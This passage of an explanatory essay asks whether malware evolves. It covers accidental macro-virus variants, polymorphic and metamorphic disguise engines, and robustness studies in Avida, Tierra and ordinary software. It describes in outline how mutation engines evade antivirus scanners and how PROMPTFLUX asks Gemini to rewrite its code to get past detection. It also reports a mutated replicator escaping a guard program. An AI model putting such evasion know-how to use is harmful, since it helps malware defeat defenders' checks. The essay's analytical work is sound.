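| The user chooses Customize | Yes | No | No |
| The user chooses Macro | Yes | No | No |

Rapi.A1 was unstable and almost immediately shrank to Rapi.A2, which was stable. A document infected with Rapi.A2 held three of the virus's macros instead of the original seven. Selection isn't needed to explain Rapi.A2's appearance, because the bug kept producing it. Rapi.A2 could have turned up wherever Rapi.A went even if it was worse at spreading.

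The shrinking also meant that one corrupted macro could produce several new viruses. Rapi's payload was in a large macro that played no part in copying and survived all three stages, so an error in that macro in the full virus created three new viruses, one for each stage. Damage to a macro that later dropped out created fewer. For example, the variant Rapi.C shrank first to Rapi.C1 and then to Rapi.A2, which was also the final stage of Rapi.A.

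Muttik notes that some of these losses left the devolved viruses unable to replicate, although antivirus programs still had to clean them up.

### How a clean-up could create a virus

The Dzt virus had two macros, and either could spread without the other. If an accident removed one of them, the other became a virus in its own right. Bontchev found that many antivirus programs could cause exactly this accident if they didn't yet recognise Dzt:

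1. The Concept virus infects Word's global template and installs four macros, one of them named FileSaveAs.
2. Dzt infects the same template. It installs a macro named FileSave and another named FileSaveAs, which overwrites Concept's macro of that name.
3. An antivirus program detects Concept and deletes every macro that has one of Concept's four names. This removes Dzt's FileSaveAs as well.
4. Dzt's FileSave macro is still there and goes on spreading as a new virus, Dzt.B.

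Researchers had already found Dzt.B when they discovered this, so it isn't clear that the first copy arose this way. But the same mistake could have produced it many times.

Antivirus programs therefore caused variation as well as selection. Bontchev recommended that they identify every macro exactly before deleting anything. If a document contained part of a known virus along with macros the program couldn't identify, the program should leave them all alone and ask the user to send in a sample.

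### Macros from other viruses and innocent programs

WordBasic copied macros by name. A virus that was supposed to copy its own FileSaveAs macro would copy whatever macro had that name, even if it came from somewhere else. Researchers called this *snatching*. Chess notes that if one half of Dzt reached a computer that already had a macro with the missing half's name, it would copy that macro along with itself. A harmless macro written in someone's office could spread around the world this way.

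Viruses could also pick up macros from each other. The security company F-Secure describes Showoff as a virus that has three macros and displays messages. According to Chess, some variants of Showoff contained a macro that originally came from another virus, Rapi.

Researchers called it *mating* when two viruses on the same machine combined into a new one. Muttik says that such hybrids existed and replicated successfully, unlike most offspring of Spafford's two Macintosh strains. In Office 97, two viruses could merge inside a single module, that version's equivalent of a macro. Neither worked if both used the same function name, because this caused an error. But the two could spread together if one infected documents as they opened and the other as they closed.

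Even antivirus macros became parts of viruses. Microsoft had released a set of macros called ScanProt to deal with Concept. One of Bontchev's customers suspected an infection and downloaded ScanProt to check for it. The infection turned out to be a virus called Cebu. Cebu's author had apparently assumed that an infected document would contain only the virus's own macros, so the virus copied every macro it found. ScanProt's macros soon spread with the virus to the customer's other documents. Muttik knew of many viruses that had picked up a ScanProt macro.

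CAP, which Bontchev says a 14-year-old in Venezuela wrote, picked up other macros despite its author's precautions. It put a percent sign in the descriptions of its own macros and copied only macros with that mark. But if a macro with no description overwrote one of CAP's, Word kept the old description, including the percent sign, and CAP copied the new macro as its own. Because one macro performed nearly all of CAP's functions, the virus could still spread after most of the others were lost or replaced. Bontchev's company gave up treating each combination of macros as a separate virus.

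Macro viruses had been picking up working parts for years before Iliopoulos and colleagues proposed borrowed functions, and nobody had to write an "evolutionary function" for this to happen. These cases support the claim that a program can often take in a borrowed part and keep working. They give much less support to the idea that the part will be useful. In most documented cases it added nothing useful, though Bontchev warned that the CAP virus could pick up a destructive macro from another virus and begin deleting files on certain dates.

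### Translation into Word 97

Word 97 couldn't run macros written in WordBasic, so it automatically translated the macros in older documents, including viruses, into Visual Basic for Applications. The final version refused to translate macros containing text from some well-known viruses, but Microsoft had already distributed tens of thousands of test copies without a working safeguard.

*The Macro Virus infestation is slowly spreading to the latest version* reconstructs what happened to Wazzu, a virus that randomly moved words around and sometimes inserted the word "wazzu". Somebody, probably using a test copy of Word 97, opened an infected document and saved it, which translated the virus for the new version. The translated virus worked much like the original and began to spread among Word 97 users. The article reports finding it in a file on Microsoft's website a few weeks after the release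 of Office 97.

Translation changed the virus much more than any corruption did, leaving hardly any code in common with the original. Random errors on that scale would have destroyed it. The translated virus still worked because Microsoft's engineers had designed the converter to preserve what a macro does, though nobody intended to produce a new virus.

The conversion could also produce slightly different versions of the same virus on two machines, because a computer's tab-width setting could affect the spacing in the translated program. Conversely, Bontchev found that three variants of Wazzu would all turn into the same Word 97 virus.

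Successful translations were fairly rare. In *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, Bontchev counted 2,143 known Word viruses in July 1998, of which only 94 had a known Word 97 version. People must have made some of those 94 deliberately, because they came from encrypted viruses, whose automatic translations could never replicate. Researchers were reliably finding only five translated viruses in circulation. Random corruption created new variants much more often.

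### Accidents outside macros

Machine-code viruses occasionally survived accidents too. Chess describes how a bug in Frodo sometimes corrupted a small part of the virus. The damage was in the payload, so the virus still spread normally. When the payload eventually ran, it froze the computer instead of overwriting part of the hard drive.

Most scanners missed the corrupted variant of CIH, so the damage probably helped it spread. Iliopoulos and colleagues give no figures for how far it spread. Any advantage would have been temporary, since an antivirus company could add the variant to its list as soon as somebody sent in a sample.

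Machine-code malware could also combine without either program changing internally. Many viruses infect program files, and a worm is often a program file, so a virus can infect a worm. The worm then carries the virus to new computers whenever it copies itself. Iliopoulos and colleagues mention that the Pinfi virus travelled on worms in this way, and say that security products did not always recognise the infected worms.

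Botezatu (2012), in *Virus infects worm by mistake*, reports that the security company Bitdefender found 40,000 such combinations among 10 million files, or about one in 250. In one, the virus Virtob had infected the worm Rimecud. The 40,000 are samples, so they could include many copies of the same combination. Botezatu expected the combinations to do more damage than either malware author intended. But *Bitdefender researchers find evidence of viruses infecting worms* (2012) notes that Bitdefender had shown no evidence that they were more destructive than the same virus and worm running separately on one computer. It seems more plausible that the virus would spread further, since worms generally spread better than viruses.

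Botezatu also suggests that an antivirus program might remove the virus but leave the worm slightly altered, so that a scanner looking for the original worm would miss it. The scenario was hypothetical, though Dzt shows that clean-ups could have such effects.

### Whether any variant outspread its parent

Selection certainly removed the variants that couldn't replicate. It is less clear whether it favoured any that could, and Chess gave only hypothetical examples. In one of them, a virus has one macro that spreads it whenever a document opens and another that displays a silly message whenever a document closes during March. Every March, people notice the message and remove the virus. Then a user with the virus happens to install a harmless set of macros, one of which overwrites the macro that displays the message. The altered virus carries the harmless macro and no longer displays the message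 that alerted people to it.

Chess called this "classic evolution", and it would be natural selection acting on an accidental change. It could be slow, though. Suppose one infection in 1,000 is of the silent type, and each March people remove 90% of the noisy infections but only 20% of the silent ones. The ratio of silent to noisy infections then grows eightfold each year, and if nothing else changes, the silent type becomes the majority after the fourth March. Word 97, which could not run the old viruses, was released less than two years after Concept appeared.

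Antivirus software could act much faster. Chess also imagined a widely used scanner that recognised only one of Dzt's two macros. A copy that had lost that macro would do better than the full virus until the scanner's makers updated it to detect the copy.

The best available check on whether anything like this happened is the WildList, the volunteers' monthly record. Wells (1997), in *The WildList*, shows which of 46 participants had reported each virus by December of that year, and Wells (1998), in *The WildList*, does the same for the following October. The table compares the number of participants who had reported some original viruses and their altered forms:

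| Original and altered form | Likely cause of the change | December 1997 | October 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Npad.A and Npad.D | Corruption | 27 and 3 | 30 and 3 |
| Johnny.A and Johnny.A1 | Loss of a macro | 9 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Wazzu.A and its Word 97 version | Translation | 27 and 4 | 28 and 3 |
| Laroux.A (an Excel virus) and its Excel 97 version | Translation | 14 and 10 | 22 and 12 |
| Showoff.A and Showoff.C | Unknown | 3 and 6 | 8 and 6 |

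In the first four pairs, the original was ahead both times. Laroux's translated version came closest, probably because it could infect Excel 97, while the original could infect only older versions.

Showoff.C is the one possible exception. In December 1997, twice as many participants had reported it as had reported the original, Showoff.A, but Showoff.A was ahead by the following October. It is also unclear whether Showoff.C was an accident. Chess doesn't identify which Showoff variants carried the macro from Rapi, and somebody could have written this one deliberately.

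A variant could easily have spread modestly without showing up in these figures. They count the people who reported a virus, not the computers it infected. The reports also accumulated over a year or more, which favours older viruses. Rapi.A readily turned into Rapi.A1 and Rapi.A2, but neither month's main list includes either variant, so participants may well have reported all three as Rapi.A. Two reports of Johnny.A1 don't prove that it spread from one place to the other, because two users could each have deleted the same macro.

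CAP is the most serious gap. By October 1998, 30 participants had reported it, as many as had reported Npad.A. Bontchev attributes its success partly to antivirus programs that couldn't remove it properly for months. Its changing set of macros caused much of their difficulty. Some of those changes were accidental, so accidents may have helped CAP as a whole. But the WildList has only one entry for CAP, so we can't tell from these figures whether one combination of macros spread better than the others.

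### Variation without cumulative adaptation

There is no documented case of cumulative adaptation in macro viruses, in which successive changes make a virus better and better at spreading. Some changes did build on one another, as when corruption damaged Rapi's payload and the altered virus then shrank in stages. The corrupted CIH variant had one useful change, but no second one is on record.

This fits half of what the medium reading predicts. If brittle machine code was holding malware back, a more forgiving language should have produced many more viable variants, and it did. Useful changes should have followed, but they did not appear, which fits the engineering reading better. However, most of the accidents removed or damaged something, and the viruses had only a few years before Microsoft changed the language. A later update to Word 97 also kept the translated viruses from spreading.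 Macro viruses are therefore good evidence that tolerance of errors isn't enough for rapid adaptation, but weak evidence about much longer periods.

Chess expected that people would write the most significant new macro viruses intentionally, and that evolution through accidental changes would mainly add to the number of viruses and make more work for antivirus companies.

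## Malware written to change its own appearance

The accidental variants of macro viruses were only a small part of the variety in malware, and much more of it comes from deliberate disguise. A security company that tells files apart by their exact contents will count two copies of a virus as two samples if they differ by a single byte. If a virus encrypts itself with a new key for every copy, a million infections can produce a million distinct samples of one program. The number of samples is therefore a poor guide to how many different things malware can do, and it doesn't show whether any malware has evolved.

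Attackers often change a program's appearance themselves by *packing* the file, which means compressing or encrypting it and adding a short routine that unpacks it when it runs. Hamlen, in *Stealthy Software*, calls packing the most widely used way of making copies look different. In March 2005, at least five variants of the Bagle worm appeared in a single day. Virus Bulletin found that they were largely the same program, repacked to get past scanners. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that the people behind the Storm worm likewise sent out thousands of differing files.

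Some of the most sophisticated malware hardly varied. Hamlen notes that copies of Stuxnet, which destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, were all roughly the same. So were copies of the spying program Flame, which operated for more than two years before anyone discovered it.

### Encrypted, polymorphic and metamorphic malware

Early scanners searched files for a *signature*, a sequence of bytes known to belong to a particular virus. Cascade, which appeared in 1988, encrypted most of its code to hide it from these searches. An infected file contained a short decryption routine followed by the encrypted body of the virus. But the routine was the same in every copy, as Ször and Ferrie point out in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, so scanners could search for the routine instead.

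A *polymorphic* virus varies the decryption routine as well. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007) dates the first family to 1990. Soon afterwards the virus writer Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine (MtE), which others could build into their own viruses to give each copy a new routine. In tests by Bontchev, most scanners missed some of the files infected with MtE-based viruses, occasionally as many as 10%. However, the virus underneath the encryption never changed, and it had to be decrypted in memory before it could run. Antivirus companies learned to run a suspicious file inside a simulated computer, wait for it to decrypt itself, and search the result.

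A *metamorphic* virus rewrites all of its code, so it has no constant body to uncover. One of the most complex was Zmist, which a Russian virus writer called Zombie released around 2001. It replaced its own instructions with equivalent ones and added useless ones. To infect a program, it took the program apart, placed itself among the pieces, and rebuilt the program so that it still ran. Sometimes it infected nothing and only added a jump after every instruction in the program, leading to the next instruction. Ször and Ferrie saw no crashes in their test infections, although they say that nobody, including Zombie, had expected this to work.

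Machine code can evidently keep working after a great deal of change if somebody has chosen the changes carefully. Zmist made only the kinds of change that Zombie had selected because they preserve what a program does. The medium reading relies on machine code being brittle, but that brittleness is a problem for *random* changes.

### How a few choices produce a trillion forms

The simplest metamorphic engines only reordered a virus's routines. BadBoy had eight routines and could put them in any order, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 forms. Ghost had ten routines and therefore 3,628,800 forms. Ször and Ferrie say that search strings could still detect both viruses.

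Swapping instructions for equivalent ones multiplies the possibilities much faster. A program can double a number, for example, by adding it to itself or by multiplying it by two. If a virus contains 20 instructions that each have four equivalent versions, the engine can produce 4<sup>20</sup> forms, or about 1.1 trillion. If it can also put ten routines in any order, the total is about 4 billion billion programs, all of which infect the same files in the same way.

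### Variation without inheritance

Polymorphic viruses make copies of themselves that vary in appearance. This variation can affect survival, because a scanner may recognise some forms and miss others. The differences are usually not inherited, however, because the virus's mutation engine gives each copy a new appearance regardless of how well the last one evaded detection.

Ször and Ferrie describe a situation that could easily look like evolution. In their example, a virus based on MtE infects all 1,000 programs on a computer, and the scanner misses 10% of infections. The owner restores the 900 detected files from a backup, but the virus in the other 100 soon infects them again. This time the scanner misses 90 of the 900, which makes 190 undetected infections. After 22 rounds there are about 900 undetected infections, and eventually the scanner finds none, even though every program is infected.

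If the virus spreads to another computer, the scanner will again catch about nine copies in ten, because the engine creates a new decryption routine for each. The virus therefore hasn't become resistant, though it seems to have, because it doesn't pass resistance on to its copies as resistant bacteria do to their offspring.

Simile, a metamorphic virus from 2002, made each new version of itself by removing the redundant instructions that earlier generations had added as a disguise, then reordering the code and adding new redundant instructions. Beaucamps observes that the stripped-down code was roughly the same in every generation, which made the virus vulnerable to scanners that monitored memory.

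### Engines that passed something on

Some engines changed the virus less often. Zmist rewrote its body only once for each computer it infected, so the infected files on one machine shared the same body. A form that a scanner missed could spread throughout that machine before the virus changed again. If an engine changed the disguise in only one copy out of 100, a form that the scanner missed would pass to 99% of its offspring, and selection could make it common. But the advantage, like that of the corrupted CIH variant, would last only until the scanner's makers added detection for that form.

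Bistro, another metamorphic virus, could also rewrite code at the start of the programs it infected. If it infected a worm, the worm might then copy the altered code exactly, because an ordinary worm has no engine to change it again. Ször and Ferrie warned that a virus with this ability could endlessly turn old malware into new variants that scanners didn't recognise. Copies of these variants would keep the changes, but the rewriting was again meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

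Simile came closest to evolving. Each copy discarded its parent's disguise but inherited 24 settings, which Beaucamps compares to genes. Each setting controlled the odds of a particular choice, such as whether to encrypt the virus. Whenever a copy made a choice, the odds of making it again rose slightly, and its offspring started with the new odds. If scanners were better at catching encrypted copies, most survivors would come from lines that had avoided encryption, and they would use it less and less.

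In the procedure that Beaucamps describes, one choice changes the probability by an average of about 0.4 percentage points. Suppose a lineage starts with a 50% chance of encrypting and makes that choice once per generation, and scanners remove every encrypted copy. After 100 generations, the surviving copies have about an 11% chance of encrypting.

This meets all three conditions for evolution. Some of the settings affected behaviour, such as how many files the virus infected. But selection could only adjust the 24 settings that the virus's author had provided, and Ferrie calls this "a kind of evolution" that can't produce new behaviours. Chance could also easily be mistaken for selection here, because each choice becomes more likely once it has been made, so a lineage would tend to drift towards one extreme or the other even without antivirus software.

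Simile probably had few opportunities to adapt. In *Striking Similarites*, Perriot, Ször and Ferrie report signs of a minor outbreak in Spain and found that the virus was so complex that it sometimes ruined the files it was trying to infect. One of its three known variants came from somebody who changed the message it displayed but understood the code so poorly that the new message rarely appeared correctly.

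### Zellome's evolution inside each copy

Iliopoulos and colleagues list the worm Zellome as a failed attempt at self-evolving malware. Its genetic algorithm evolved only the formulas for unscrambling the worm. Each time the worm's engine ran, it scrambled the worm in a new way, then searched for a formula that reversed the scrambling, starting from 16,384 random ones. The search usually took 50 to 150 generations.

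Virus Bulletin's analysts noticed that every successful formula in their tests contained a square root. This makes sense because the scrambling involved squaring numbers, which a square root undoes. Zellome's engine evolved its formulas from a new random set for every copy, so it had to rediscover the square root each time. Because copies did not inherit this useful discovery, there was no evolution from one copy to the next.

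Zellome may have fallen short of its author's plans, since the analysts thought he might have intended to generate more of the program this way and then scaled back. The finished worm also had more basic problems. Two versions lacked a file they needed to build new copies, and every version before the fifth crashed on Windows XP before it could send any email.

Flibi, a later virus, copied itself with random errors in its code, which its descendants inherited. Ferrie reports that each byte of a new copy had a 0.02% chance of a flipped bit, which is about two errors in a 10,000-byte file. There was also a 20% chance that up to 32 bytes would disappear.

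### Malware that has a language model rewrite it

Conventional engines can only use the rewriting rules that their authors supply. Researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas tried to get around this limit with Frankenstein, an experimental program that rebuilds itself from fragments of ordinary software. Hamlen shows two versions of one of its routines, one made from parts of the Windows calculator and the other from parts of Microsoft Paint. Frankenstein can take more forms with each program it encounters, but its function stays the same because the fragments must together carry out a fixed list of steps.

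A language model can rewrite a program even more freely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, malware the group identified in June 2025. It was built to regularly ask Google's Gemini model for new code that would get past antivirus software. It also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared network folders, so it could have become a worm that rewrote itself.

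PROMPTFLUX did not update itself because its update function was switched off. It only saved Gemini's replies to a log file. Google concluded that the program was still in development or testing and couldn't compromise a victim's device or network. The company disabled the accounts and other resources behind it.

That version passed on no rewritten code, but another was designed to have Gemini rewrite the whole program every hour. Gemini was asked to preserve the program's main parts, including the rewriting procedure, so each rewrite would start from the previous one. Changes could therefore build up, unlike with an engine such as MtE, which always disguised the same underlying virus. However, the request was for a better disguise, so any change in function would have been an accident. Google gives no example of a lineage that had gone through such a series of rewrites.

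A long series of rewrites might eventually have broken the program. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of leaving the program working, a program rewritten every hour would have only about an 18% chance of still working after a week. A large enough population could survive such losses, and selection would then favour versions that were hard for the model to break. But every copy would need access to Gemini, and the request included an instruction to keep the same access key in each new version. Google could stop the rewriting everywhere by cancelling that key.

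Other malware has used language models in real attacks without rewriting itself. Google found that a hacking group backed by the Russian government had used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. This program had a model write commands for collecting documents, ran them, and sent the results to the attackers. The commands varied, but the program did not add them to its own code. Newer samples were better disguised, which Google attributes to continued development.

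The same seems to be true of CLOSEDQUORUM, which security researchers described in September 2026. According to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026), it consults DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action. Markovic's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that the security group Cisco Talos has released CAIRN, a free tool for finding malware that uses AI. A program like CLOSEDQUORUM can behave differently on every computer, which the older engines never did. But unless it saves what it learns and passes it to its copies, each copy starts out the same.

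So far, AI has not made malware much more likely to succeed. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks examined 405 malware samples with links to AI and found that only 12, about 3%, had reached computers in real use. The sample wasn't limited to malware that rewrites itself.

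## How well program code survives random change

Zmist's changes were harmless because its author had chosen them, but the medium reading depends on how often random changes are harmless. Iliopoulos and colleagues say that ordinary PC machine code tolerates only fractions of a percent of random changes. Schulte, Fry and colleagues found in *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) that ordinary programs tolerate more than a third. These figures are about a hundred times apart, but they describe different kinds of change and different tests of survival, so they conflict less than they seem to.

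### Measuring robustness

A common measure of *robustness* is

R = N/M

where M is the number of possible changes of some kind, and N is the number that aren't lethal, meaning that the changed program can still replicate.

In a toy language with four instructions, WAIT does nothing, COPY adds one more instruction to the offspring, LOOP returns to the start, and STOP ends the program. The program WAIT, COPY, LOOP copies one instruction per pass until the offspring is complete. Each of its three instructions could change into any of the other three, so there are 9 possible changes (M). Any change to COPY or LOOP is lethal. Changing WAIT to LOOP or STOP is also lethal, because the program never reaches COPY. The program still replicates if WAIT changes to COPY, so N is 1 and R is 1/9, or about 0.11.

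The neutral share of this program is zero, because the only change it survives makes it copy itself faster. In real programs, the two measures differ mainly in how they count changes that are harmful but not lethal. A program that replicates at half speed counts towards R, at least until faster programs crowd it out.

### CoreWorld, Tierra and Avida

*Core Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) presented work done with CoreWorld, an early attempt to evolve self-copying programs. CoreWorld used Redcode, the language of Core War, a game in which programs compete for control of a simulated computer's memory. Rasmussen made the copying instruction occasionally make errors, nearly all of which were lethal. According to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, replicators of only two instructions often took over CoreWorld. When the experimenters added a more complex working replicator, copying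 errors eventually drove it extinct.

Redcode had two weaknesses. Its instructions carry *arguments*, numbers that give the memory locations they act on. If an error changes the instruction, the old arguments rarely suit the new instruction, and if it changes an argument, the instruction acts on the wrong location. Programs could also write over each other, so a single broken program might damage hundreds of others before it stopped running.

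Thomas Ray's Tierra avoided both problems. A program could protect its memory, and its instructions had no numerical arguments. To jump to another part of itself, a program searched for a marker, a short pattern of instructions that otherwise do nothing. It could still find the marker if a new instruction shifted its position, whereas a jump of a fixed number of instructions would land in the wrong place. *Learning and Complexity in Genetic Auto-Adaptive Systems* reports that Tierra had exactly 32 instructions, each written as five bits. Five bits have 32 combinations, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction.

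Avida, a later system, gives each program its own memory, which other programs can't write to. Its instructions also have default behaviour. For example, one instruction adds 1 to a particular stored number unless a marker after it specifies a different one. If an error removes the marker, the instruction is still valid and adds 1 to the default number.

In *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages* (2002), Ofria, Adami and Collier separated the effects of Redcode's two weaknesses by running a version of the language in Avida, where programs couldn't damage each other. Protecting memory kept the populations alive but didn't enable them to adapt. Over 99.7% of changes to code that the programs used were harmful, and in 100 trials of at least 2,000 generations each, no beneficial change appeared after the first 70 generations.

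The finer details of a language seem to matter less. In *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, Bryson and Ofria (2013) tested many modifications of Avida's instructions in seven environments, with 200 populations for each combination. Two modifications helped substantially in most environments and a few did harm, but most had no systematic effect. One of the two helpful modifications let programs specify arguments more precisely while keeping the defaults. So arguments don't prevent evolution as long as an instruction still works without them.

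### Where the figures for PC code come from

Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that malware in machine code can't evolve, using two figures they cite from Ofria and colleagues. For a population to evolve well, between 10% and 40% of changes should ideally be neutral, but for x86, the instruction set of ordinary PCs, the share is only fractions of a percent.

That paper does not test x86 code. Its closest result is for Redcode, where fewer than 0.3% of changes were harmless. Redcode resembles machine code in tying instructions to arguments, so this result is reasonable but indirect evidence about x86 code.

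The text of the paper doesn't mention a range of 10% to 40% either. The range might come from the paper's chart of how robust Avida's programs had become by the end of the experiments. If so, it describes how robust the programs became, which isn't necessarily how robust they needed to be to start evolving. However, Adami is an author of both papers and may have known of other results.

The hand-written ancestor in Avida had a robustness of only 0.005, which means that 199 out of 200 possible changes harmed it. Ofria and colleagues attribute this to "clumsy human design". The ancestor's descendants evolved greater robustness and went on to acquire new abilities. The Redcode programs started from a similarly low figure but made no such progress.

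A low share of neutral mutations in one hand-written program is therefore weak evidence that its descendants can't evolve. Their ability to evolve depends more on whether a series of small changes can lead to sturdier versions of the program in the same language. Hardly anyone has measured this for real malware.

### Sperl's programs on an ordinary PC

Sperl came closest to measuring how well program code survives random change, by comparing two programs. One was Sperl's self-copying Windows program from 2010, which used a code layer modelled on Tierra and Avida. The other was a 2005 program that randomly changed its own x86 code.

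Both files contained padding, bytes that the program never uses. Changes to padding do no harm, so their number shows how often changes occur. Working code contains only the changes that the program's ancestors survived. After several hundred generations, the x86 program had 0.127 common changes per byte of padding and 0.015 per byte of code, which suggests that about 12% of changes to the code were survivable. Sperl reports 42% for the tolerant layer, but the calculation contains an error. The density of changes that Sperl gives for the padding would make it about 63%.

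These estimates are rough, because the x86 figure is based on only ten changes and relatives that share a change aren't independent evidence. Even so, 12% is dozens of times higher than Redcode's figure and falls inside the range that is supposed to suit evolution, although Sperl still called x86 code very brittle.

A second experiment, from 2011, supports the claim that the new layer was tolerant. Sperl took a population in which each program made three copies and raised the rate of random bit flips until the population died out. This happened when somewhere between 84.5% and 89.7% of copies had at least one flipped bit. If every flip had been lethal, each program would have averaged fewer than one working copy even at the lower of these rates, and the population would have died out well before the rate got that high.

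### What selection favoured

Tolerance did not lead to much adaptation. In Sperl's first long run, copies that had lost the ability to mutate took over. This could not have happened in Tierra or Avida, where the simulated computer introduces the errors and no program can switch them off. Sperl's program had to carry its own source of errors, because an ordinary computer makes so few when it copies a file. Since that source was part of the program, selection was able to remove it. *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity* (2017) points out a similar trade-off in organisms, where proofreading and DNA repair increase robustness but reduce evolvability.

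Something similar happened in Avida, although its programs couldn't stop mutating. An Avida program needs its own length to copy itself. The ancestor found it by searching for a marker at its end, which still worked if the program grew. Many descendants instead located their copying loop and doubled the distance to it, which was faster. If a program has 40 instructions and the loop starts 20 instructions in, doubling gives the right length. But if an error adds an instruction after the start of the loop, the program still calculates 40 when its length is 41. With Avida's standard instructions, only 18% of populations kept a flexible method. The others had become faster but could no longer grow easily.

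In Sperl's next run, a guard program deleted clones, which forced mutation to continue. Each survivor had roughly 192 changes, and 153 of these were present in all 100 files that Sperl sampled. The survivors evidently shared a fairly recent common ancestor, so the result mostly shows how much change a single lineage could survive.

About seven and a half hours into a run in 2011, a mutation let some copies largely escape the guard against clones. Sperl didn't work out how, and the guard was a simple program that nobody was updating. Still, the escape is a small example of an unplanned change apparently helping a program survive a control meant to remove it.

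The same experiments also tested what happens when random code becomes active. Sperl gave a program a long stretch of random instructions that it normally skipped, and mutations sometimes activated part of the stretch. In one case, 33 random instructions ran without disturbing the program. None of the activated parts was known to do anything useful.

### A large neutral share in ordinary programs

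Schulte and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, including the search tool grep, web servers and four small sorting programs. Each change deleted, duplicated or swapped whole statements of source code, or whole instructions of Intel assembly code, which is machine code in a form that people can read. A change counted as neutral if the program still passed all its tests. The team changed only code that the tests ran, since changes elsewhere would have inflated the share of neutral changes.

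On average, 36.8% of the changes were neutral, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Assembly code did no worse than source code.

The survival rates may be high because the tests were weak. Software engineers usually take a high survival rate as a sign that the tests are too permissive, as *Software Entropy* (2026) does. Some of the results support this explanation. One audio program had a survival rate of 22.1% with one set of tests and 72.3% with another. In a deliberately weak test of a sorting program, which checked only that it compiled and didn't crash, 84.8% of the changes passed.

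Weak tests can't account for the whole result, though. The four sorting programs were simple enough to test thoroughly, and 26.7% of changes to them were still neutral. The researchers also examined 35 neutral versions of one sorting program by hand, and all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spacing of their output and ten in internal values that didn't affect the result. Six did unnecessary work.

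Neutral changes could also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues made one change after another to a sorting program of fewer than 200 lines and kept only versions that passed the tests. After 250 changes, the programs still worked and were more robust than the original.

Some changes that looked neutral turned out to be useful. The researchers planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and generated 5,000 neutral versions of each program, without using any test that could detect those bugs. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one version passed the hidden test. This is evidence of a limited kind of evolvability. Many of the repairs removed a faulty statement or corrected a value. One bug that no version repaired was a call to the wrong function. Fixing it would have required finding the right function elsewhere in the program and giving it suitable arguments. A virus that needed a new way to spread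 would face a problem more like this.

### How both results can be true

The figures so far come from quite different measurements:

| Code | Kind of change | Test of survival | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redcode in Avida | Errors in code the program uses | Replicates at least as well as before | Under 0.3% |
| Avida's hand-written ancestor | One instruction replaced | Replicates at least as well as before | 0.5% |
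| x86 program of 2005 | Mostly small random changes to the file | Still has descendants after hundreds of generations | About 12% |
| Sperl's tolerant layer | Flipped bits | Still has descendants after hundreds of generations | 42% (or 63%) |
| 22 ordinary programs | Whole statements or instructions deleted, duplicated or swapped | Passes its tests | 36.8% |

The changes in the last row were unusually gentle. They used whole instructions from a working program, which are always valid and have arguments that made sense somewhere. The researchers also changed the assembly code before an assembler turned it into a finished program. The assembler recalculates the length of each jump, so deleting an instruction doesn't misdirect the remaining jumps. If a virus file loses a byte, everything after the gap moves and nothing corrects the jumps across it, so they land in the wrong place.

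The researchers acknowledge that a competent programmer could devise kinds of change that produce almost any neutral share. There is therefore no single figure for x86 code, because the share depends on the kind of change.

Passing a set of tests is also different from replicating. A sorting program that takes twice as long still passes, but a replicator that takes even slightly longer is gradually outnumbered by faster ones. If one type takes 1% longer to copy itself than another, the ratio of the faster type to the slower one doubles in about 100 generations. For this reason, Ofria and colleagues could treat nearly all harmful changes in Avida as fatal.

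Replicating is sometimes easier than passing a full set of tests. The copy of the Frodo virus with a damaged payload would have failed such tests, but it spread perfectly well. The corrupted Word macros could also spread as long as their copying code worked.

The true figure for a typical machine-code virus hit by a copying error probably lies between the extremes. Redcode differs from x86, and its figure counts every slight disadvantage as a failure. The figure for ordinary programs comes from kinds of damage that copying errors seldom cause. Sperl's 12% concerns real x86 replicators but rests on very little data. Estimates of how many chances malware had to evolve should therefore use a range of values, from well under 1% to at least 10%.

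This uncertainty weakens the simplest form of the medium reading. If programs could survive a tenth of errors, brittleness alone would not explain why malware never adapted, and the rarity of copying errors would have to explain much more of it.

### Replicators from random code

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues obtained replicators from random bytes in an invented language and also in the simulated instruction sets of the Z80 and the 8080, two real processors from the 1970s. Evidently, machine code does not always prevent replicators from arising.

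The Z80 experiment started with a grid of random 16-byte programs. The first replicators copied themselves two bytes at a time. Later ones used a single built-in instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and these took over.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* reports a test of self-copying 32-byte Z80 programs. The early replicators needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, so damage anywhere could interfere, while the later ones needed only a few. The researchers changed one, four or eight bytes in 100 programs of each type. At all three levels of damage, the later type was significantly more likely to keep copying without error. It took over even when no tasks were rewarded, though more slowly, so in this experiment selection produced sturdier replicators in real machine code.

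These replicators had a great deal of help from their surroundings, however. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts program soups with simpler simulated worlds, in which the rules are basic and a replicator has to contain its own machinery for building copies. Ordinary computers lack several of the conditions that made the soups so favourable:

| In the experiments | On an ordinary computer |
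|---|---|
| The system regularly runs strings of bytes as programs, whatever they contain | Most bytes are data, and nothing tries to run them |
| Each program can write directly over its neighbour | The operating system normally keeps programs out of each other's memory |
| In the Z80 experiments, an address outside the available memory wraps round to a valid one | Using an invalid address usually makes the program crash |
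| Copying a few bytes into the space next door is enough to reproduce | A virus has to find a suitable file or machine and leave behind something that will run |

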